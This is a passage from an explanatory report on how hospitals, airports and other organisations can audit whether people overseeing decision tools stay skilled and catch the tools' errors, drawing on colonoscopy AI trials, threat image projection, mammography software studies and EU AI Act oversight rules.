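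Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas, high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers without the tool than with it, and suggest that the tool's boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues give rates of 4.6% without the tool and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% and 0.7% for cancers.

But the reply also gives counts, which do not match the percentages if each group had 2,356 patients. The 79 high-grade adenomas in the unaided group would be 3.4% of patients, hardly more than the 3.1% for the 72 in the aided group. The percentages may be shares of all growths found, in which case the tool would lower them just by finding more small growths. The number of cancers still differs, with 31 in the unaided group and 16 in the aided group. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance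 about 4% of the time in groups of equal size, which is much weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.001.

Okumura and colleagues respond that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed a tool to see them. They think unmeasured differences between the patients probably explain the gap. They may well be right, but if the matching left more patients with cancer in one group, it may have left other differences too, and the reassuring result on deskilling depends on the same kind of observational data.

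The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication so far, though Mori worked on both it and the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Doctors judged the size by eye, and a polyp could count without microscopic confirmation that it was an adenoma.

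| | Before the tool | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group's unaided rate fell by 1.1 points. Treating the procedures as independent gives a 90% interval from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 2.1, which would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. But the group had only six doctors. Three got worse and three got better, with changes ranging from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 13. If each doctor's change counts as one observation, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 8, so a loss as large as the one in the Polish study remains possible.

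The inexperienced group improved with the tool and showed no significant lasting change after adjustment. Some of these doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and all had gained many months of experience by then, which could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with a tool later performed better, but the study followed only six endoscopists.

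Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they measured something different from the Polish researchers. The Polish doctors worked without the tool on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The last Norwegian phase lasted months, so a brief drop at the start would have had little effect on the average. Both results could therefore be right if regular users search less actively on unaided days but recover once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have lost nothing because they had never relied on the tool, which did not improve their results. The Polish study is more relevant to a hospital worried about sudden failures, because the hospital's doctors will still be regular users when the tool fails.

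### Designs that would settle it

The simplest improvement on the Polish study is to also follow comparison centres without the tool over the same months. As with the two hospitals' trainees earlier, the auditor subtracts the change at the comparison centres from the change at the centres with the tool. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which the auditor can partly check by comparing their trends over several earlier months. The comparison centres add random error, so detecting a 6-point effect would take about 1,700 unaided procedures per period in each group, even if the effect were the same for every doctor.

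Staggering a tool's introduction allows a comparison between centres that have it and centres still waiting for it. All four Polish centres got the tool within 19 days, so its effect coincided with winter and the suspension of screening. The table shows how the centres could instead have introduced it in random order.

| Months | Centre A | Centre B | Centre C | Centre D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool |
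| 4–6 | Tool | No tool | No tool | No tool |
| 7–9 | Tool | Tool | No tool | No tool |
| 10–12 | Tool | Tool | Tool | No tool |

Centres with the tool switch it off on randomly chosen days, and the auditor compares those unaided procedures with unaided procedures at the other centres in the same months. A national event such as the suspension of screening would affect both groups. If the unaided rate fell at each centre only after that centre introduced the tool, there would be much stronger evidence that the tool was the cause. With just four centres, a local change such as a new head of department could still mislead the auditor, so a real audit should include more.

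Random tool-off days are not enough to measure deskilling directly, because every doctor at the centre still uses the tool on other days. An auditor can instead randomly assign doctors to use the tool or work without it for six months, then have both groups perform unaided procedures on patients whom the booking system assigns at random. A third group could use the tool but have one unaided session a week, which would show whether regular practice prevents a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the tool in a random order. Effects from the first period may carry over into the second, so the auditor should also analyse the first period separately.

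The evidence of benefit is mixed enough to justify a trial, though some doctors may object that withholding the tool is unfair to patients. Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these tools in 2025, and that her own hospital stopped using one after detecting adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it.

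## Monitoring operators while the tool is in use

Few workplaces can run a randomised trial of every tool they buy, and operators keep changing after a trial ends. Auditors therefore also need evidence from ordinary work, which comes from four main sources.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases, which have known answers and which the auditor places in ordinary work | How often operators catch a particular kind of problem | Whether the tool caused a low score |
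| Random withholding, in which a computer switches the tool off for randomly chosen cases or shifts | How much the tool currently helps or harms | Lost skill, because all the operators have used the tool |
| Tool outages | How operators cope when the tool fails without warning | Whether poor results come from losing the tool or from whatever else went wrong that day |
| Logs of overrides and review time | Changes in how operators respond to the tool's advice | Whether the operators were right |

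### How airports seed threats

Bombs are so rare in baggage that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many real ones they find. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to what screeners see. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, it typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags. The test works like this:

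1. The software places a threat in the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag that contains one.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. A message tells the screener whether the software had inserted a threat. If it had, the screener checks the passenger's bag again without it. If it had not, staff search the bag.
4. A screener who doesn't press the button gets a message about the missed threat.
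5. The software stores the result under the screener's personal login.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids giving screeners any sign that an artificial threat is about to appear. Threats must appear in varying positions, and the system must be able to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. Airports may use stored images of whole bags only where screeners cannot see the real bags, and a screener should not normally see the same image twice within a year.

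In the United States, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) review the scores every month and send anyone below a secret target for extra training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The TSA also runs about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which local role players try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. But GAO found that, in every year it examined, some airports had failed to send their threat image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. As a result, the TSA could make only limited use of its test results to improve training.

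### Do seeded scores reflect real performance?

Buser and colleagues had four years of data from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and nearly 1.2 million artificial threats. They compared screeners' hit rates on the artificial threats with the results of about 1,200 covert tests. Screeners who found more artificial threats also found more of the real items used in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's hit rate was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

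The scores overstated screeners' performance, however. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for artificial threats. The size of this gap depends partly on how difficult the airport made its covert tests. An airport can use the scores to compare screeners or follow a trend, but it should not expect someone who scores 90% to find 90% of real bombs.

One possible reason for the gap is that screeners recognise the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of images, and 24% contained visible flaws. Some threats seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay at an odd angle to everything around them.

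These flaws raised the detection rate less than easy bags did. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners searched images from the earlier sample. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. When the researchers left out bags with few items, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so airports should place more of their artificial threats in such bags.

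Remembering test images can also inflate operators' scores. Buser and colleagues found that hit rates at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had improved or had begun to remember the images. An auditor can check by holding back some images and introducing a few at each review. If operators do worse on the new images than on equally difficult old ones, they are probably remembering the old ones.

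### How many seeded cases an auditor needs

Suppose a hospital seeds 20 cases a month into each radiologist's work, and one radiologist normally catches 90% of them. The standard error is the typical distance between her measured score and the score she would get over a very large number of similar cases. For a hit rate h and n seeded cases, it is

standard error = √[h(1 − h) ÷ n]

After one month and 20 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20), or about 7 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points could easily be chance. After three months and 60 cases, it is about 4 points, and a fall of 10 points is much less likely to be chance.

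The hospital might decide to investigate if she misses 11 or more of the 60, when it would expect 6. If her true hit rate had fallen to 80%, this rule would catch the fall about two times in three. If her hit rate had not changed, she would still trigger the rule about 3% of the time. A hospital with 50 radiologists would therefore investigate about seven a year whose hit rate had not changed, so it should respond first with more testing, not discipline.

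The calculation assumes that the auditor knows her normal hit rate from a long earlier record. If the only baseline is another 60 cases, it is also uncertain, and three months is usually too short.

A hospital can detect a decline across a team sooner than a decline in one person. Ten radiologists together judge 200 seeded cases a month, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the hospital could detect a 10-point fall across the whole team within a month. But if only one of the ten gets worse by 10 points, the team's average falls by just one point. The hospital should therefore watch both the team's monthly average and each person's score over a longer period.

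Airport data support this caution about individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. Reliability reached 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, after about 100 artificial threats per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which required between 159 and 324 threats, depending on the half-year. The number rose towards the end because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum. Screeners at that airport saw fewer than 60 artificial threats a month on average, so it would have been a mistake to send them for retraining based on one month's score.

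### Adapting the method to decision tools

The scanners in that study had no automatic explosive detection, so the scores measured how screeners performed without a decision tool. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool harms its radiologists' performance has to seed their workload with test cases that the tool does not flag or gets wrong, and have unaided radiologists judge the same cases for comparison.

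Seeding only a few cases keeps most cases normal, as they are in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the women had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the separate session. A test in which cancer is common may therefore overstate the share of cancers that radiologists find in the clinic.

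Seeding can also change the performance it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), psychologists at Michigan State University had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding extra trials with a known target and feedback helped students find more targets in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O. When all the extra trials contained the same letter, students improved at finding only that letter. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, not from the feedback.

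Searching for letters, as the students did, is very different from reading scans, but the results suggest a risk for any seeding programme. If a hospital seeds only one kind of tumour, its radiologists may get better at finding that kind while remaining just as likely to miss others. The seeded cases should cover every kind of problem that matters, particularly those the tool handles badly. The seeding itself may also be raising radiologists' scores, so a hospital cannot assume they will perform as well after the programme stops.

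Staff may also change how they work to raise their scores. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and a screener who pressed the button for every bag would find every artificial threat. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded no usable false-alarm rate. A hospital can avoid this problem by seeding normal cases as well and scoring false alarms on them. It should also compare the scores with results from a test that staff do not recognise as a test, as airports do with covert tests.

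A screener who flags a bag and learns from the feedback message that the software inserted nothing may conclude that the bag is safe, when it could contain a real bomb. The message should therefore include an instruction to investigate. In a hospital, someone also has to intercept seeded cases before they enter a real patient's record, take up a biopsy appointment or lead staff to call an emergency team.

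### Withholding the tool at random

Organizations can routinely check the tool's effect by withholding it from randomly chosen cases, the method researchers used in the Dane County bail trial. A computer should choose the cases, because a manager might switch the tool off only on quiet days. The software should still record its recommendations for these cases without showing them to operators. Operators may put off difficult cases until the tool returns, as some programmers did in METR's second trial. The auditor should therefore count each case as the computer assigned it, with or without the tool, even if the operator found a way to use it.

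Withholding a useful tool can injure someone. In the hypothetical hospital, nurses catch 92 of 100 deteriorating patients with the display and 68 without it. If 1,000 patients deteriorate each year and the hospital withholds the display for 5% of them, the nurses will catch 34 of those 50 instead of 46, so 12 patients will miss a timely rescue because of the check. The 95% confidence interval for the unaided rate would run from about 54% to 79%, which is narrow enough to confirm that the display helps, but not to show whether the nurses' unaided performance has changed since last year.

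Having the nurse answer before she sees the tool's output, as in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, is much safer because she can still change her answer before it affects the patient. The hospital gets an unaided decision, and the process takes only about a minute longer. However, the nurse knows she will see the output, so she may check less carefully than she would without the tool. To find out, the hospital can withhold the output completely in simulated shifts, where no patient is at risk.

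If the hospital must withhold the tool's output completely, it can exclude the patients most likely to be harmed, have a second person review the unaided decisions, and set in advance the number of bad outcomes at which the check will stop. The check should also stop once the answer is clear, because further withholding would risk harm and add little information.

### Learning from outages

A tool outage is a natural experiment, meaning a change in the operators' conditions that no auditor planned. When a network fault shuts off a whole ward's display without warning, an auditor can study how nurses cope in the first hour after an unexpected failure, which is what hospitals worry about most. No ethics committee would let an auditor cause such an outage deliberately.

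Outages are rarely a fair comparison. A fault that stops the display may also cut off laboratory results, and servers may fail more often when the hospital is busiest. Managers may call in extra staff, which would hide a loss of skill. Outages also tend to be short, so they provide few cases. Suppose a hospital has three outages in a year, and nurses catch six of the nine patients who deteriorate during them. The 95% confidence interval for that 67% runs from about 30% to 93%, so the nurses could be dangerously dependent on the display or hardly affected.

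The hospital can make the analysis better by deciding beforehand what staff will record, including when the outage began, what else failed and who came to help. The best comparison is with wards where the display kept working during the same hours. Afterwards, the auditor can run the software on the stored data to see which patients it would have flagged, then check whether the nurses missed mainly those. Hospitals with the same display could also combine their records. The auditor should analyze scheduled maintenance separately, because staff who know that the display will be off can prepare.

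### Override logs and review time

An override is a decision that goes against the tool's recommendation. Most tools can log overrides automatically, so managers often watch the override rate. A fall in this rate may mean that the tool has improved or that operators have stopped checking its recommendations.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 cases a month, each with two possible answers. In June, the override rate is the same whether the tool has improved or the operators have become less attentive.

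| | Wrong recommendations that operators overrode | Right recommendations that operators overrode | Override rate | Operators' final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 9.6% | 76 |
| June, if the tool has improved | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 6.8% | 58 |
| June, if operators check less | 36 of 100 | 32 of 900 | 6.8% | 96 |

The auditor can tell whether the tool has improved or operators are checking less by scoring all decisions, not only overrides, against what later happened. Scoring only the overrides would be quicker, since there are few of them, but it would point to the wrong conclusion. In January, 63% of overrides were right. That share falls to 44% if the tool has improved and to 53% if operators are checking less. The share falls further with a better tool because there are fewer errors to correct, so more of the overrides are mistaken.

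The auditor therefore also has to score a random sample of the recommendations that operators accepted. In a sample of 200, about 4 would be wrong if the tool had improved and about 14 would be wrong if operators were checking less. The log should also record the software version, because an update can suddenly change the override rate.

Review time can help the auditor decide which decisions to examine. If a radiologist accepts a recommendation before the scan has finished loading, she cannot have checked it. A long review time proves little, since she may have left the scan open while she answered the telephone. If managers set a minimum review time, operators may just wait before they click. If operators must give a reason for every override, they can choose the first reason on the list or accept the advice to avoid the trouble. Review times and override reasons are therefore safer to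 use for selecting cases to check than for setting targets.

### Approving the work of AI coding agents

Approval logs from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on a programmer's behalf, are hard to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, normally asks for permission before it takes actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully users read them. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a user could produce the same approval rate by refusing 7 harmless requests and approving the dangerous one.

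Users can also let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

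That would be a sensible way to supervise a reliable agent, but it turns the programmer into the kind of monitor that Bainbridge worried about. The figures don't show whether people interrupted when the agent was wrong. The experienced users chose to keep using the product, so they may have behaved differently from the start.

A software company can get a clearer measure of how well its reviewers catch faults by seeding their normal queue with code changes that have known faults, along with sound changes of similar length, and counting how many of each they approve. A separate system has to block the faulty changes from reaching customers. The company should also test how reviewers handle permission requests. For instance, an agent could ask to delete files unrelated to its task, in a copy of the project where nothing valuable can be lost.

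### When the decision hides the outcome

Scoring decisions against outcomes is difficult when the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose a tool recommends a biopsy for 200 patients. Doctors agree in 150 cases and find 45 cancers. They override the tool in the other 50, so those patients have no biopsy. In the hospital's records, none of the 50 has cancer, and every override looks right. If cancer were as common in these patients as in the 150 who had biopsies, the doctors would have missed 15 cancers.

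In a bail court, missing outcomes can make caution look better than it is. When a judge overrides the tool and sets bail that the person can't pay, no record can show that the decision was wrong, because the person was never released, whereas the error is recorded when a judge overrides the tool to release someone who then disappears. Scoring judges only on recorded failures would encourage them to detain more people.

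Auditors can recover some of the missing outcomes by waiting. Breast-screening programmes, for example, count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, as the MASAI trial did. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European screening recommendations, reports that interval cancers make up roughly 15% to 40% of cancers in a screened population, and that 30% to 50% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram when specialists looked again.

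*Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes how re-examining a woman's earlier mammograms after her cancer is detected can separate tumours the radiologist never noticed from those the radiologist noticed but judged harmless. An auditor could use this method to find out whether a tool makes radiologists search less thoroughly. Reviewers who know that a woman developed cancer will find suspicious signs more easily than the original radiologist could, so the auditor should mix in mammograms from healthy women and not tell the reviewers which are which.

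The hospital in the biopsy example could follow its 50 patients for two years. If five develop cancer, the doctors probably missed at least some of those cancers, and slow-growing ones may still be undetected. An independent panel could give an earlier answer by judging a random sample of the overridden cases and recommending more tests where it disagrees with the doctors. The auditor should show how the result would change under the best and worst plausible assumptions about whatever remains unknown. Because the answers to seeded cases are known from the start, the hospital can use them for early warning while it waits for real outcomes.

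### Computer-aided mammography after adoption

Older mammography software shows why monitoring has to continue after a promising test. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms. With the software, they identified cancer in 42.1% of readings of women who had it, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of healthy women, up from 16.9%. From these averages, d′ is about 0.5 with and without the software. Since d′ measures how well the radiologists could tell who had cancer, they had apparently only become more willing to recall women.

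Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) found similar harm in practice. According to NEJM Clinician, their study covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 US sites between 1998 and 2002. Seven sites introduced computer-aided detection software during that time, and their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that sensitivity rose, but not significantly, and that the researchers called for larger studies to measure the benefit.

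AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study by Gromet that did not find harm. Single readers with the software found more cancers than single readers without it and recalled only slightly more women.

The larger study was *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). It compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the software had no measurable benefit.

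The result was worse for the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software. Their odds of detecting a cancer that was present were 0.53 times as high with it (95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). The study did not assign mammograms at random, and the interval is wide, so the true loss could be large or very small. Current AI systems work differently, and MASAI found a benefit from one of them. US clinics had been using the older software for well over a decade when Lehman and colleagues published their results.

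## Using audit results to approve, restrict or withdraw a tool

Hospitals, courts and airlines often accept a decision tool that makes errors because a trained person makes the final decision and is expected to catch them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this arrangement as common in medical imaging, where software advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient's safety. It adds that many safety-critical fields have a stricter standard, under which developers are expected to show that a system is safe before anyone uses it, without relying on a person to step in. A hospital that relies on its nurses to catch a tool's errors needs equally good evidence that they can.

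### Can people oversee the tool?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that this evidence is usually missing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they expect people to do things research suggests they can't do reliably, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also thinks the policies do harm by making flawed tools look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

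People sometimes catch a tool's errors at work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made a risk tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The Dane County judge also outperformed the risk tool on two of three outcomes.

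People also value human decision-makers for reasons other than their ability to catch a tool's errors. A defendant can argue with a judge, and voters or a higher court can hold the judge to account. That may justify keeping a judge in charge, but it doesn't show that the judge will notice a wrong risk score.

The hotline study shows that oversight can work, but a hospital can't assume that its own nurses will do as well with a different tool. Green's proposal takes this into account. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both to public review before adopting the tool. An audit can supply that evidence if it establishes four things:

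- **Detection.** Operators notice the tool's errors at a stated rate, with separate figures for missed cases and wrong recommendations.
- **Time.** They notice early enough to prevent harm.
- **Authority.** They can overrule the tool, and colleagues act on their decision.
- **Durability.** They can still do all this after months of use.

Failures accumulate across the steps. Suppose nurses notice 80% of a tool's errors, notice 90% of those in time, and get colleagues to act on 90% of the errors noticed in time. They then prevent harm from 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the errors. A hospital that measured only the first step would overestimate this share.

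### A decision rule

Before the test, the people responsible for patients set an equivalence margin for each kind of case, which is the largest acceptable loss in operator performance. The margin limits only losses because improvement is acceptable. The tool passes on a kind of case if every value in the 90% confidence interval for the change in performance is better than this limit. It fails if every value is worse, and the result is unresolved if the interval includes the limit. The hospital approves the tool only if it passes on every kind of case.

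The table applies this rule to a hypothetical tool that warns nurses about deteriorating patients. Out of every 1,000 patients, 100 deteriorate, and the tool flags 70 of them. It also wrongly flags 50 of the 900 stable patients. Each percentage is the share of patients whom nurses judge correctly.

| Patients | Largest acceptable loss | Unaided | Aided | Change in points (90% interval) | Result |
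|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in realistic proportions | 2 points | 80.6% | 88.7% | +8 (+6 to +10) | Pass |
| Deteriorating, flagged | 5 points | 80% | 90% | +10 (+5 to +15) | Pass |
| Deteriorating, not flagged | 10 points | 60% | 30% | −30 (−40 to −20) | Fail |
| Stable, wrongly flagged | 10 points | 70% | 66% | −4 (−11 to +3) | Unresolved |
| Stable, not flagged | 5 points | 82% | 92% | +10 (+8 to +12) | Pass |

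The tool raises accuracy by 8 points, as a vendor could truthfully say, but all of that gain comes from stable patients. Per 1,000 patients, nurses using the tool raise 85 false alarms instead of 168, but they catch 72 deteriorating patients instead of 74. They catch seven more of the deteriorating patients the tool flags and nine fewer of those it misses.

Some hospitals might accept two more missed patients in exchange for 83 fewer false alarms, since false alarms take nurses away from other patients. They would have to state this trade-off before the test, and they could no longer claim that nurses catch what the tool misses. A hospital that wants to make that claim should set a minimum detection rate as well as a margin. If it had required nurses to catch at least half of the patients the tool missed, this tool would have failed that test too.

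The hospital allows a larger loss on cases the tool gets wrong because operators who sensibly rely on a good tool will sometimes follow its errors. If the hospital allowed no loss on these cases, it would reject nearly every useful tool. The break-even calculation described earlier can help set the margin, provided it counts the extra damage from a missed emergency.

Requiring a tool to pass every row keeps a bad tool's chance of passing the audit at or below 5%, because a tool that is unacceptable in any row has at most a 5% chance of passing that row. But it also makes a good tool more likely to fail. An acceptable tool with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 90% requires about a 98% chance on each test, which takes more cases. The auditor should therefore choose a few important kinds of case and test enough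 of each.

None of these results shows what happens after months of use. The hospital can approve a tool for a limited period on a few wards, then compare the unaided performance of nurses on those wards with that of colleagues who have worked without the tool. It should set the acceptable difference between the two groups before the period begins.

### Choosing a remedy

A failed test doesn't always mean that the hospital should reject the tool. The best remedy depends on which test it failed.

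| What the audit found | First remedy to try | If the retest also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss true cases that the tool does not flag | Change the display so that a missing flag does not look like an all-clear, or require a brief check of unflagged cases | Use the tool only where someone else checks those cases |
| Operators follow wrong recommendations | Require a first judgment before the advice appears | Withhold advice on the kinds of case where it is often wrong |
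| Operators overlook a fact that the tool leaves out | Show the fact, or state that the tool ignores it | Exclude cases that depend on the fact |
| Operators' unaided performance falls behind that of colleagues | Schedule unaided practice | Use the tool only where there is a tested backup |

Redesigning the display is popular because it requires no extra work from staff, but the evidence for it is mixed. Annotations did not protect nurses from misleading predictions in the experiment by Morey and colleagues, and explanations have sometimes made people more likely to follow wrong advice. Telling operators exactly what the tool leaves out is more promising, but nobody has shown that such a notice still works after a year of daily use.

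**Requiring a first judgment** has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about meals with an AI's help. Some designs forced people to think, such as by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

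Requiring people to record their own judgment before seeing a tool's answer may also lead them to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a judgment first doesn't reliably protect skill either. In the health-claims study that Trattner describes, people who had to commit to a judgment before seeing the assistant's answer did no better when they later worked without the assistant, and possibly did worse. A hospital should try requiring a first judgment when the main problem is wrong recommendations, and should also retest cases where the tool is right.

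Scheduling unaided practice makes sense because people lose skills they don't use, but there is no good trial of it among experienced clinicians. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* uses the example of an automatic infusion pump in intensive care, and recommends training and exposure so that staff can take over if the pump fails. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a position statement on heart ultrasound, lists deskilling as a concern but proposes education in data literacy, AI interpretation and quality assurance. This education may help staff question a tool, but it doesn't give them practice in reading heart scans alone.

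In the study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots still flew well by hand but struggled to keep track of their position without the computer. This suggests that nurses may need more practice in deciding which patient to see first than in taking measurements. They can practise on past cases, so no patient has to go without the tool's help.

Restricting the tool works if the hospital can tell beforehand which cases go wrong. For example, it could switch the tool off for maternity patients if the tool often misses their signs of decline. The display must then show that the tool is off, because a nurse might otherwise take the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient is well. Restricting which operators can use the tool is harder to justify. The analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues suggested that mammography software made the best readers perform worse and helped weaker ones, but it included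 only six top readers and needs confirmation.

A hospital should **withdraw the tool** if the tool brings no benefit, or if serious harm remains after the hospital has tried the remedies. But sudden withdrawal can hurt patients. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, nurses would miss 24 more of every 100 deteriorating patients if the display were suddenly removed. A hospital in that position should retrain its nurses first and then withdraw the display one ward at a time, unless the display is causing more harm than its sudden removal would.

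After any remedy, the tool needs a retest on new cases with the original margins. Suppose the hospital in the invented example redesigns the tool's display and finds that nurses now catch 54% of unflagged patients, compared with 60% unaided, a change of −6 points with an interval from −15 to +3. The redesign has probably helped a great deal, but the interval still includes losses of more than 10 points, and the true detection rate could be below half. If the estimate stayed the same, the hospital would need roughly five times as much data to pass the 10-point margin, so improving the display again may be cheaper.

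The hospital should also retest after any software update that could change the tool's errors. AI Frontiers reports that organisations have used the results of Joint Activity Testing to decide whether to accept, reject or invest more in a tool. The researchers want to enable such tests earlier in development, before changes become too expensive.

### Does unaided skill still matter?

Some would say that people don't need to keep a skill if a tool outperforms them at it. Few people worry that accountants can no longer add long columns of figures by hand. Unaided practice also takes time that staff could spend with patients.

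Ordinary outages are a weaker answer to this objection than they seem. In the hypothetical hospital, nurses who have always had the display catch 14 more patients per 100 than nurses who have never had it, but 10 fewer when it fails. If the display is down for a share u of the time, its net benefit per 100 patients is

14(1 − u) − 10u

The display has a net benefit unless it is down more than 58% of the time. At 1% downtime, it saves almost 14 patients per 100, while only 0.1 per 100 are lost because of the decline in skill. That decline would therefore be a poor reason for a hospital to reject the display.

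If a cyberattack shuts the display down for three weeks at a hospital where 1,000 patients deteriorate each year, about 58 will deteriorate during that time. Nurses who have lost their skill will miss about six more of them than nurses who never had the display. A few hours of practice a year might prevent much of that loss of skill, so even a rare failure can justify the practice, but it isn't a reason to give up the tool.

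Unfamiliar cases are another problem for the objection. A tool that beat people in a test may still do badly on cases unlike those in the test, such as a new disease or data from a new type of sensor, and the hospital may not find out until someone with independent judgment notices. Hospitals also need some people who can work without the tool to establish the reference standard for the next audit. If every expert has learned to judge cases the way the tool does, a panel of experts may repeat its errors.

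A hospital that relies on nurses to catch the tool's errors can't also claim that their own judgment no longer matters. To recognise a wrong estimate, a nurse has to be able to judge the patient herself, or at least notice signs that contradict the estimate.

It could instead stop claiming that she is a safeguard. The tool would then have to be safe enough to work alone, including on the cases it gets wrong. This can be reasonable for a narrow task with a reliable backup, especially since people who perform worse than a tool often worsen its results by overriding it. The objection therefore holds when the tool is better on every important kind of case, has a backup that doesn't depend on the lost skill, and has passed its audit without credit for human correction. Few tools that score patients' risk are likely to meet all those conditions.

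### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Under *Article 14*, developers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

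Article 14 doesn't state what share of errors overseers must catch, and it requires no test of whether they catch any. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text as it stood in May 2026, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk within the meaning of the Act. They must keep any automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before most interval cancers appeared.

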